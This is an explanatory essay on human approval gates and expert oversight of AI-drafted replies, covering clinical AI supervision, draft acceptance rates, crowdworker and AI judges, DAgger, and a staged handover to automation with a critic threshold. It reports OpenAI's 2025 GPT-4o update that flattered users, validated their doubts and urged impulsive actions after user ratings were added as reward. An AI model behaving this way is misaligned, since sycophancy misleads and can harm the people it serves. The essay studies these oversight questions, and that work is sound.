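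A record of no stops could mean that AMIE made no dangerous errors or that the supervisors missed some. Deciding between the two takes separate evidence, and Brodeur and colleagues collected some. Physicians who hadn't supervised a given conversation rated it afterwards, mostly favourably. They marked AMIE down for its questions about past illnesses in two cases, family history in four and medication in one. The researchers also checked patients' records eight weeks later and found that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had left out the final one in 10 of 98 cases. A count of interventions would not have revealed these faults, though they needn't have justified a stop and nobody could have known the final diagnosis at the time.

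The sample is also small. Even if the supervisors missed nothing, zero events in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, because

$$(1 - 0.03)^{100} \approx 0.05$$

Halfway through, the researchers switched AMIE to a faster underlying model to reduce delays. Each model was therefore used in only about 50 conversations, and the corresponding limit for that number is nearly 6%. The clinic had also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, where errors might be more dangerous.

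The patients' own doctors could have acted as a second check, since they were supposed to receive a transcript and summary before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, the doctors said they hadn't had a chance to read either document. One reason was that staff had to store the transcripts securely and then email them. These patients could still be questioned again at their appointment, whereas a customer who is sent a refund reply that nobody has read has no later step at which a mistake could be caught.

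### Drafts in the doctor's inbox

Many American hospitals let patients write to their doctors through a website, and some now have a language model draft the answers. In *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024) followed nine Colorado clinics where GPT-4 drafted replies for nurses, medical assistants and clinicians. Staff used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts, or 12%.

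The use rates Hu and colleagues collected from other hospitals are also low. In one pilot, the average was 20%. In another, by Afshar and colleagues, the rate was 17.5% at first and 35.8% in a later period that included nurses. Clinicians in that pilot used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

Companies have long since replaced the models used in these pilots, but later research shows the same pattern. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which covers publications up to September 2025, reports that in live pilots use was low, nearly every draft was edited before sending, and time savings were inconsistent. A Dartmouth study published in 2026 compared AI drafts with the replies primary care physicians had written in 146,000 conversations. The drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant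 or inaccurate medical details, according to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*. Nobody edited these drafts in live use, so the study could only estimate the editing burden. It also treats the physicians' replies as the standard, which could penalise a draft for including something useful that a hurried physician had left out.

A low use rate suggests that clinicians aren't accepting drafts blindly, but they may not have read the drafts they didn't use. A busy physician might open the message, know the answer and type it. If developers recorded that as a rejection, they would train the model against drafts that could have been good. The same problem arises in the shop whenever an expert starts typing before the candidates have loaded.

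Using a draft also doesn't prove that someone checked it. Every draft that went out from the Colorado clinics carried the words "Automatically generated and then edited by", followed by a name, whether or not that person had changed anything. In a survey, 67% of nurses thought the drafts carried minimal risk of giving incorrect information, compared with 28% of clinicians. That may be because nurses receive simpler messages, or because they trust the drafts more, in which case they may also read them less carefully. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

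Careful reading matters because some drafts are dangerous. Researchers at Mass General Brigham judged 58% of GPT-4's replies to patients acceptable without editing, but 7% unsafe if left unedited. Because most drafts are acceptable as written, clinicians could learn to stop checking them.

Drafts haven't reliably saved time. In the pilot with 20% use, staff spent as long reading and writing as before, although their scores for workload and exhaustion fell. Tai-Seale and colleagues found that physicians spent significantly longer reading and no less time replying. This is disappointing for hospitals that hoped to save doctors time, but somewhat reassuring about safety, because a clinician who checks a draft has to read it as well as the patient's message. Large time savings might come from better drafts or from less checking, and a hospital couldn't tell which by measuring time alone.

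When clinicians edit AI-written notes about a visit, they mostly correct medical content. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edited passages from 200 notes. Tests and orders appeared in 40.0%, symptoms in 30.3% and medication in 27.3%, while only 7.2% involved changes of tone or certainty. The clinicians made more insertions (556) than deletions (393), so they were adding missing details as well as removing wrong ones. These edits would be much more useful for training than changes to a polite closing. But the sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how many errors they missed.

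One project in Hu and colleagues' review trained a model on clinicians' replies, but not on how they handled drafts. The developers fine-tuned one version of LLaMA on 499,286 exchanges between patients and clinicians, and a second version on the same exchanges plus 5,000 answers written by GPT-4. Four physicians rated both versions' replies to ten messages, and the second version scored significantly higher. Ten messages is a very small sample, but the result fits what T-Tech found when it fine-tuned one model on operators' rewritten replies and another on a stronger model's answers.

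### What improves the check

Review can work well. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Notes may be easier to check than replies, because a clinician can compare the text with her memory of the visit, while someone who approves a refund reply has to look the facts up.

Experience also helps, but not enough, as the mammogram experiment showed. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, the popular idea of having the system explain its suggestion doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase people's trust in a wrong answer. Training people to use AI looks more promising. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot* cites recent work in which physicians seemed to benefit more from a language model when they had also had such training, though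 a larger average benefit doesn't prove that they caught more errors.

Several hospitals improved the drafts instead. Developers in Colorado added the assessment and plan from the clinician's last note to the model's instructions, which made some replies more useful. In Yan and colleagues' project, physicians accepted significantly more drafts after the developers had revised the instructions several times, and patients rated the tone and quality higher. Afshar and colleagues' revisions reduced the number of "thumbs down" ratings but didn't change how often clinicians used the drafts. Better drafts leave fewer errors to catch, but they don't make experts better at catching those that remain, and experts may become worse at it after seeing many good drafts in a row.

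A program can take over part of the check when the error is easy to define. AMIE's screening program looked only for individual medical advice. Raters found that AMIE avoided giving any in 90.0% of interviews, compared with 71.7% for the early-career physicians and 91.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The study didn't test AMIE without the program, so how much the program contributed is unknown. A shop could similarly use a program to block any draft that offers compensation, which would leave the expert more attention for errors that are harder to define.

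A shop could measure its experts' attention by planting errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did with radiologists. It would occasionally show an expert a draft with a known mistake, make sure the draft could never reach a customer, and exclude it from the training data. If she caught 14 of 20, her estimated catch rate would be 70%. With an acceptance rate of 90% on ordinary drafts, about 4.8% of the replies she approved would be bad. Twenty tests give only a rough estimate, however. Her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, which would put the share of bad replies between about 2% and 12%. The planted mistakes would also have to be as hard to spot as the system's real ones, including its omissions.

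## Whether experts judge replies better than crowdworkers, users and AI models

By planting errors, a shop can measure how many mistakes its expert misses, but not whether anyone else would miss fewer. The shop could also ask paid crowdworkers, its customers or another AI model to judge its replies, usually for less money, but they would have different information. For the boots question, a crowdworker sees the conversation and the candidate replies. An AI model can also read the refund rules if the shop supplies them. Only the expert can open the payments ledger. The customer sees neither the rules nor the ledger, but she knows what she meant to ask and, a week later, whether the money came.

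### Crowdworkers

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained Sparrow, a DeepMind research chatbot, on two kinds of judgement from paid participants. In one task, participants read an unfinished conversation, picked the best of several possible next messages and continued the conversation. In the other, participants each received a single rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then judged whether it had. Each kind of judgement was used to train a separate reward model. Both reward models guided reinforcement learning and ranked eight drafts of each answer, and Sparrow sent only the highest-ranked one.

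Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the original model broke rules roughly three times as often. Participants also preferred Sparrow's replies to the original model's. In a separate test, they chose a version that always searched the web over an earlier DeepMind question-answering system in 63% of comparisons.

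When the developers trained the model on preferences alone, people liked its replies much more, but it also broke more rules. Glaese and colleagues note that many of the people choosing between replies had never done the rule task, so they may have picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it.

Asking about specific rules also made the judgements more consistent. When participants judged the same conversations, their agreement was 0.53 for specific rules about harm and 0.37 for one general rule, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An in-house legal expert had advised on the rules about legal, financial and medical advice, so some expert knowledge reached the model through rules that other people applied. But training did not reduce violations of the rules on medical and legal advice, for which the developers had collected less data.

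Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to chat with Anthropic's models and choose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. The developers trained the models on these choices. For about five weeks, they retrained the models roughly weekly and gave the workers the new versions.

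To test whether comparisons of newer models' replies helped, they trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons of the earliest model's replies, and another on the same number drawn equally from early, improved and recent models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. An approval gate has this advantage automatically, because experts judge whatever the current system drafts. But workers' choices were harder to predict when the replies came from newer models. A reward model trained on all the data predicted 74% of choices between the earliest replies and 67% of those between the most recent.

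The crowdworkers seldom checked facts, and they often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, the rate expected if they agreed for a good reason in 26% of cases and chose at random in the rest. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned from the crowdworkers' choices. Training on thousands of choices probably averaged out some of their individual mistakes.

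Adding workers has a similar effect. If each worker is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three workers and 84% with five. But workers vary widely. In one dataset that *REALM* (2026) uses, 4,048 crowdworkers marked personal attacks on Wikipedia, and their agreement with the reference label ranged from 9% to 100%.

A majority vote can't remove an error that all the voters make. One of Anthropic's test questions was about how American presidential elections work. In the better reply, the assistant admitted that it didn't know. The worse reply was fluent and detailed but had the wrong number of electors, and the reward models scored it much higher. In the shop example, a hundred crowdworkers could all vote for the 17 March reply, because none of them can see that the refund was sent this morning.

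### Users

Users judge for free and care about the replies. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a "self-feeding" chatbot that learned from its own casual conversations. If the chatbot estimated from a message that the user was satisfied, that message became a training example of what to say at that point in a conversation. Otherwise, the chatbot asked "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and the developers later trained it to predict the user's answer.

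In the test, the chatbot had to pick the real next message out of 20. The extra training raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7% when it started from 20,000 examples of people talking to each other, and from 44.7% to 46.3% when it started from 131,000. Adding 20,000 corrections helped about as much as adding 60,000 messages from satisfied people. Training the chatbot on its own replies lowered accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%, even when the developers kept only those that seemed to have pleased someone.

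The study's "users" were crowdworkers making small talk, where either person could plausibly say what the other said. Customers and support agents have different roles, so a customer can report that a reply didn't help but often can't supply the right one. If the system asked the customer with the boots what it should have said, she might well answer "That you've sent my refund", whether or not the shop had sent it.

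OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. The updated model, released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company believes that the added ratings and other changes, including ones to memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The account doesn't show that the ratings alone would have caused the problem.

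A small example shows how an extra reward can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings have a weight of $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the two replies score

$$1 - 0.4w \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6 + 0.3w$$

The honest reply has the higher combined score until $w$ reaches about 0.57. Above that, training favours flattery, even though both sets of scores stay the same. OpenAI didn't give the weights it used.

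Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It did not use the testers' comments to train the model. The testers had noticed something that the automated tests and user trial missed, which is a good reason to give experts a say even when their complaint is vague. But they hadn't identified the problem, so the episode is weaker evidence that experts can diagnose what is wrong with a model.

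Users' choices are more reliable when they know the subject and have to deal with the consequences. The programmers in Dong and colleagues' study of code completion were both users and experts. A programmer who keeps bad code may have to fix it, whereas a ChatGPT user can give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer and never find out that it was wrong.

### Experts

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, collected 7,034 medical questions from public datasets in which ordinary users had already compared two AI replies. Three physicians then judged each pair, and a physician's choice matched the users' choice only 60% to 64% of the time.

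The physicians also disagreed with one another. All three made the same choice for 55.2% of the questions and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. Lyu and colleagues used the majority choice. Physicians do judge differently from users, but if a company replaced users' labels with one physician's, a second physician would still disagree with about 30% of them.

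GPT-5.1 used each majority choice to draft a checklist of what a good reply should contain, and physicians corrected the list until two of them accepted it. Training on the results raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult test of health conversations, from 5.2% to 22.9%. This large improvement shows that physicians' judgements can make useful training data. It doesn't show how much better they are than users' judgements, because the model was compared with itself before training and not with one trained on the users' labels. HealthBench also scores replies against checklists, which may favour a model trained with them.

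The physicians' work took 632 hours and cost $15,173, or just over five minutes and $2.16 per question. At $24 an hour, this is cheap for experts. The experts who judged answers in mathematics and other academic subjects for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) received $250 an hour.

How often experts agree depends partly on what they are asked. *MedPRMBench* (2026) asked physicians whether individual steps in medical reasoning were wrong, while *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) asked whether a clinical choice promoted a given value, violated it or did neither.

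| Question for the physicians | Agreement between two of them | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Is this step of reasoning wrong? | 84.7% | 0.69 |
| Which of two replies is better? | About 70% | 0.47 |
| Does this choice promote or violate a value? | 59.0% | 0.53 |

The studies used different cases and slightly different corrections for chance, so the figures in the last column are only roughly comparable. Still, physicians agreed most on the narrow factual question. Clearer instructions can also increase agreement. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, all three annotators agreed on 61% of correctness judgements before the instructions were improved and on 75% afterwards.

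Experts may disagree even more on general topics. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalysed 10,461 comparisons of AI replies, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts, who could also choose a tie, disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha considers this a minimum, because unanimous cases tend to be easier.

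The experts' and crowdworkers' labels ranked the six models in the same order, because many of the disagreements cancelled out in the averages. A company that only wants to know which of a few models is best could therefore save money by using crowdworkers, though with ten models Jha estimates an 86% chance that the order would change somewhere. But preference learning uses each label individually, so a policy trained on the crowdworkers' labels would learn the opposite of what the experts wanted in about one in 11 of these unanimous cases. Jha didn't train a model on either set of labels, so this work doesn't show how much that would harm a model's replies.

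### AI judges

An AI judge is far faster than any of these people. Jha ran three freely available models on a single workstation, and each took between 49 minutes and about two hours to make 5,000 judgements. The physicians in *ClinAlign* would have needed more than 400 hours for that many questions, though they were also correcting checklists.

AI judges can come close to experts on some tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports that strong models approached individual physicians' level of agreement when judging answers to medical questions. But the models had their own biases. They also rarely declined to judge an answer, so a company can't easily use them to identify which cases need a physician.

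The three AI judges in *Whose Gold?* agreed with the crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts. This may be because their developers had trained them on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha could not test this. If a company reports that its AI judge "agrees with humans", it therefore matters whether those humans were experts or crowdworkers.

Superficial changes affected the judges much more. When Jha swapped the order of the two replies, the judges reversed their preference in 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of comparisons. When the required answer format changed, one judge gave the same verdict only 47.2% of the time. Developers can deal with the order effect by asking in both orders and discarding inconsistent answers, but with the worst judge they would lose almost half of their labels.

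High agreement between AI judges can also be misleading. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used AI judgements of legal answers to build preference pairs for training and testing reward models. When other AI models judged the answers, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed. The judges had 84.3% raw agreement on whether an answer was faithful to its sources, but this was where they agreed least after correcting for chance. Raw agreement can be high by chance when most answers pass. For example, two judges who each passed nine answers in ten at random would agree 82% of the time. Models that make the same mistake about the law would also agree with each other, so a lawyer would still need to check some of their judgements.

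People and AI models may judge replies better together. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI judges with human guidance matched trusted human labels more often than AI judges or people did alone. Airbnb divides the work differently, using a model to filter inconsistent labels but not to choose the best reply.

### Which judgements need an expert

An expert is worth paying for when a judgement depends on something the other judges can't see, or when someone has to decide what the organisation should do. The shop might divide the work on its refund replies as follows.

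| Question about the reply | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| Is it clear and polite? | Crowdworkers or customers |
| Did it answer what the customer was asking? | The customer |
| Does it follow the written refund rules? | An AI judge, with an expert checking a sample |
| Has the refund been sent? | The expert, until the system can read the ledger |
| Should the shop make an exception? | The expert, and a second one if the case is unusual |
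| What should the refund rules say? | The expert |

There is good evidence for leaving some of these judgements to non-experts. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers labelled German TikTok content to train and test a hate speech detector. An expert who relabelled 120 items agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. People who speak the language can usually recognise an insult without specialist training.

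Experts can also save time by writing rules instead of labelling every reply. Lyu and colleagues worked with physicians to condense the checklists into 119 general principles, such as stating the limits of advice given without an examination. GPT-5.1 then used these principles to write checklists for 16,872 more questions. The shop's expert could similarly write her own principles for an AI judge. She would still have to handle cases the principles don't cover, and she can make mistakes, as the physicians who edited AMIE's notes did.

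To decide which comparisons to send to her, the shop could show an AI judge each pair of replies in both orders. If the judge's preference changed with the order in 24% of 10,000 comparisons, she would get those 2,400. She should also check a random sample of the other 7,600, because a judge without access to the ledger can pick the same wrong reply in both orders. If she checked 200 and disagreed with the judge on ten, she would probably disagree with it on between 3% and 9% of the remaining 7,400.

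## What happens when the expert steps back

At the handover, the shop lets some refund replies go out without the expert's approval, perhaps when she is approving 95% of the drafts. Each of those drafts continued a conversation in which she had approved or corrected every earlier reply, so the shop hasn't seen how the policy continues a conversation after one of its mistakes goes uncorrected.

Suppose the policy generates the reply "Your refund will arrive today" for the customer with the boots, and the next morning she asks where the money is. The expert always struck out that promise, so her records contain no such conversation and the policy has no example of admitting the mistake.

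### How errors compound

Researchers call training a policy to copy an expert's actions imitation learning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much this problem can cost. Suppose the policy picks the wrong action at a fraction $\epsilon$ of the steps in conversations that the expert handled. If a conversation has $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, the policy's expected total cost $J(\pi)$ satisfies

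$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's own cost. One $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake. The other comes from the number of later steps that a single mistake can spoil.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples:

1. The expert handles some conversations, and the developers train a first policy to copy her.
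2. That policy acts, and the expert records what she would have done in each situation it reaches.
3. The developers add her answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and return to step 2.

If the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches by itself is $\epsilon$, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can correct the mistake within a step or two, $u$ stays small however long the conversation is, and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$. DAgger adds a small constant to this bound and needs enough training rounds to reach it.

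The table compares the bounds for an error rate of 2% and $u = 1$. The middle column comes from an example by Kääriäinen in which copying produces

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

mistakes on average. The formula fits a sequence of yes-or-no outputs that each depend on the one before, so an error persists until a second error happens to cancel it.

| Steps | Copying, upper bound | Copying, Kääriäinen's example | DAgger, upper bound |
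|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 8 | 3.3 | 0.4 |

The comparison is somewhat too favorable to DAgger. Its 2% error rate applies to the policy's own conversations, which are messier than the expert's, so the same model would probably make more errors on them. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also notes that these bounds depend on assumptions about the learning algorithm and guarantee nothing for a limited amount of data.

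Ross and colleagues saw the effect in a racing game, where they trained a policy on a human expert's steering. When the policy simply copied the expert, extra laps of training data didn't reduce how often it fell off the track, because the expert drove nearly the same lap each time and so never showed it how to recover. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

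An approval gate collects only part of the data DAgger needs. When the expert replaces a draft, the log records her correction of the first mistake, but the conversation then continues from her reply, so she never shows the policy what to do after a false promise has gone out. To collect that data, the shop would have to send the false promise, or have a simulated customer react to it and ask the expert to answer.

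The size of $u$ also depends on the mistake. An apology can repair most of the damage from a wrong date. But if the policy has sent money to the wrong person, the expert may be unable to get it back, and $u$ could be as large as $T$, which would make the DAgger bound no better than the one for copying.

### How much of this applies to language models

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) narrows the gap between the two methods by proving that error from copying can also grow only linearly if developers use the logarithmic loss, the usual one in supervised fine-tuning. The proof assumes an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation and a model that can reproduce her behaviour exactly. Under those conditions, asking her about the policy's own mistakes brings no improvement in general.

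The shop doesn't meet the second condition, because the expert reads the payments ledger and the policy has no access to it. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines models that can't represent their expert. It finds little hope that an efficient method can keep error from growing with length in the worst case, but leaves open whether questioning the expert during training could help.

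In practice, DAgger seems to help language models that work over many steps. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small models to repair software. A larger model acted as the expert, supplying the target action at every turn and taking some of the turns itself, fewer as training went on. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way solved 27.3% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 22.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the larger model's work.

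Another measure was how far the small model's word choices diverged from its teacher's when it worked alone, with 0 meaning no difference. During ordinary fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. Training on more examples of the teacher's work had eventually made the small model less like the teacher in situations that its own actions led to. Software is an easier setting than customer support, though, because a failed test reveals a mistake at once, while a customer may not discover a false promise for days.

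Dialogue researchers have used the same idea with people. In *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (2018), a system learned from users' corrections during its own conversations. Because correcting every turn took a lot of effort, users later only rated each conversation positively or negatively at the end, and the system learned from those ratings too. However, DAgger can't train a policy to outperform its expert. Gordon-Hall, Gorinski and Cohen (2020) point out in *Learning Dialog Policies from Weak Demonstrations* that a suboptimal expert produces a suboptimal policy.

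Another reason a language model repeats its errors is that its earlier replies form part of the input for the next one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, then planted wrong totals in the models' earlier answers. The more wrong totals they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The effect also appeared in larger models, but not in models that reasoned before answering.

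Unlike planting errors, an approval gate keeps mistakes out of the conversation history. The policy's acceptance rate with the gate in place may therefore overstate how well it will do alone, especially if it answers without reasoning first.

It is less clear how far this carries over to real conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that models did 39% worse on average when simulated users revealed a request over several turns, and that they didn't recover once they had gone wrong. Liu, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not a lack of ability (*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2026). If they are right, a policy that asks the customer a question at the right moment could avoid many of these failures.

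### T-Tech's handover, stage by stage

Borovkov and colleagues describe how T-Tech hands over work in stages. Its operators use a program that shows the customer's chat and profile next to guided forms.

In the first stage, T-Tech's software only records, logging each message, click and form entry for about a week, along with what was on the screen. The developers turn these logs into structured text and fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the operator's next action. In testing, the model matched the operator's action 65.48% of the time, compared with 32.93% for the best general-purpose model they tried, which worked only from written instructions.

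In the second stage, the policy takes minor steps by itself, but an operator must approve each critical action, meaning one that affects the customer. After an override, the operator works by hand until the next critical action, and the policy then takes over again. Because operators see situations that the policy's own clicks have produced, this data is closer to DAgger's than an approval gate on replies alone would provide. (Borovkov and colleagues call the process "DAgger-like".)

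The developers then train the critic on the operators' decisions. It starts as the same language model and learns to answer "accept" or "reject" for a proposed action $a$ in situation $s$. The probability that it gives to "accept" is its score, $c(s,a)$, and the system carries out a critical action only if

$$c(s,a) \ge \tau$$

If an action doesn't pass the critic's threshold $\tau$, the system calls an operator. T-Tech sets $\tau$ so that the critic's precision, the share of passing actions that operators would accept, meets at least a target such as 90%.

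Suppose the shop's critic scores 1,000 proposed replies and gives 800 of them at least 0.5. If the expert would accept 600 of those 800, precision is 75%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 might leave 500 replies that qualify, of which she would accept 450. That meets the 90% target, but the other 500 replies go to her.

In testing, T-Tech's critic had a precision of 74.68%, compared with 70.84% when the score was the policy's confidence in its own proposal. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, had earlier learned a safety threshold for automated driving from a measure of the model's uncertainty. T-Tech's critic, like the automatic voter in Evorus, learns directly from what people approved. The critic might still reach 90% precision with a stricter threshold, but Borovkov and colleagues report neither the threshold they used nor its precision in service.

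The last stage begins with calibration. Actions that pass the threshold go ahead, but an operator still reviews the final step of every session. The developers adjust the threshold based on how often operators reject that step or have to repair earlier work. After calibration, the system may complete whole sessions alone.

T-Tech can also reverse the handover. It divides conversations by topic and trains a separate policy and critic for each. If precision, customer satisfaction or another measure gets worse on one topic, the system requires approval on that topic again. The developers collect new corrections, retrain both models, set a new threshold and start again with calibration. Topics with too few examples to train a reliable critic stay in the approval stage.

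The paper is inconsistent about whether the agent can send messages without human approval. In its description of the last stage, any critical action that passes the threshold can go ahead, and it counts sessions that finished without an operator. Its ethics statement, however, says that sending a message requires explicit human approval. A company that wants to copy the process would need to find out which applies, because without that approval the agent could promise someone £20 before anyone had checked the message.

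### What automation saved

Borovkov and colleagues randomly assigned customers, about 15,500 per group, either to operators working without the system or to the automated process. Over a week, operators' active time per customer was 227 seconds without the system and 139 seconds with it, a 39% reduction, and the system completed 45% of sessions by itself. Trained assessors who did not know who or what had handled each conversation scored how correctly it had resolved the customer's issue. The scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

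A session counted as automated if the system was waiting for a customer who never replied. Some of those customers had what they needed, but others may have given up. The system also probably handled the easier cases. If each customer had one session, the remaining 55% of sessions would have taken operators about 253 seconds each, longer than the old average.

Another trial isolated the effect of removing the operator's final check, which cut active time from 187.66 to 150.13 seconds. Borovkov and colleagues call this a 25% decrease, but it is a 20% decrease, because the 37.53 seconds saved are 25% of the new time, not the original. Saving a fifth of operators' time is a strong incentive to drop the final check.

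Operators' approvals in the second stage show where automation was ready and where it wasn't.

| Proposed critical action | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Transfer the chat | 91.7% |
| Click a control | 86.73% |
| Close the chat | 84.81% |
| Send a message | 50.81% |

Operators would reject more messages than transfers even if the policy were equally good at both, because they can object to a message's facts, tone or length, but only to whether a transfer is needed. Still, a shop that mainly automates replies shouldn't expect T-Tech's savings, because most of its work would fall in the last row.

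### What a rejection means

To find out why operators overrode the system, annotators read samples from 9,370 rejections over four days and scaled up the results.

| Reason for rejection | Share | An equivalent in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | 43.2% | The draft answers only one of the customer's two questions |
| Acceptable proposal | 37.2% | The expert makes a correct reply sound warmer |
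| Limits of the system | 6.9% | The customer has sent a photo of her postal receipt, which the model can't see |
| Other | 12.7% | A mixture of rare causes |

Operators rejected some acceptable proposals because they preferred to do an optional check first or follow a different permitted procedure. The log records these rejections in the same way as rejections of false statements. Some model errors occurred because software had cut important messages or actions out of the model's input. The developers estimated that this might explain up to 26% of rejections.

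The corrections still improved the policy. It was tested on cases where operators had overridden it, so its starting score was low. Trained on 170,000 ordinary examples, it matched the operators' actions in 14.88% of these cases. Adding 40,000 corrections raised this to 25.72%, while accuracy on ordinary cases barely changed (71.25% before and 71.07% after). The policy still chose differently from the operator in about three-quarters of the overridden cases, though some of its choices may have been acceptable.

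Preference learning on pairs of a rejected action and the operator's replacement lowered accuracy from 76.03% to 69.97% with DPO and to 68.73% with a related method.

Borovkov and colleagues suggest three reasons. Rejected cases are harder than ordinary ones, so training on the pairs shifted the policy away from the cases it usually handles. Many pairs recorded a preference rather than a correction. Certain replacements also recurred often, such as clicking a control instead of sending a message, so the policy could satisfy the training objective by clicking more often regardless of the situation. Nobody tested these explanations separately.

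Judging whole sessions might help, because an operator can more easily tell whether a series of steps worked than whether each step was the best one. But a single verdict doesn't show where a session went wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) studies assistants that misread an early message and only later make a proposal that the user rejects. Its method lists what the assistant inferred from each exchange, considers what the user might really have wanted, and estimates which inferences would then be wrong. It drops inferences that are probably wrong and asks the user about those that might be. This cut the average number of extra turns needed to recover by 46% to 79% compared with the best alternative tested. A shop could use a similar method to decide which earlier reply the expert should correct.

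The noise in rejections also affects the critic. If experts reject acceptable drafts, the critic learns to call them in too often, which wastes their time. Bad drafts that experts approve without reading are more dangerous and harder to detect, because the precision target counts those approvals as successes.

### Why 90% precision is not 90% of sessions

A session can contain several critical actions. If operators would accept each one with probability $p$, independently of the others, they would accept all $t$ of them with probability $p^t$. For five actions at T-Tech's example target,

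$$0.9^5 = 0.59$$

So only 59% of five-action sessions would contain nothing an operator would reject. With seven actions, the share would fall below half. For 90% of five-action sessions to pass without a rejection, precision would have to be about 97.9%.

However, operators sometimes reject acceptable actions. If 37.2% of the rejected actions were acceptable, as in T-Tech's sample, 6.3% of all actions would be faulty and 72% of sessions would have no faults. Operators also miss errors. If they caught only half of the faulty actions, the true rate would be 12.6% of all actions, and 51% of sessions would have no faults.

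The share of clean sessions also depends on whether faults occur independently. If every rejected action fell in the same tenth of sessions, the other 90% would be clean at the same precision. That would be much easier to manage, because the shop could find out what the faulty sessions had in common and keep them behind the gate. Borovkov and colleagues don't report how many critical actions a session contains or how often faults occur together, so nobody can work out T-Tech's real figure from the target.

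### What audits would need to measure

After the handover, the expert sees mainly the replies that the critic scored low. Her acceptance rate will probably fall even if the system hasn't changed, because the easy cases no longer reach her. The replies that the critic wrongly scored high never reach her. For example, if the shop shortens its refund time from 14 days to 10, the dialogue policy may keep writing "14 days" and the critic may keep scoring it high, because experts accepted that wording hundreds of times.

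Audits therefore need a random sample of the replies sent without approval, whatever their scores. The sample should cover every topic, since a policy that learns from whole conversations may come to favour topics that get less review. Assessors would need to judge whether each reply was right by checking its claims against the rules and the shop's ledger. If they judged only whether they would have accepted it, their preferences would add noise again.

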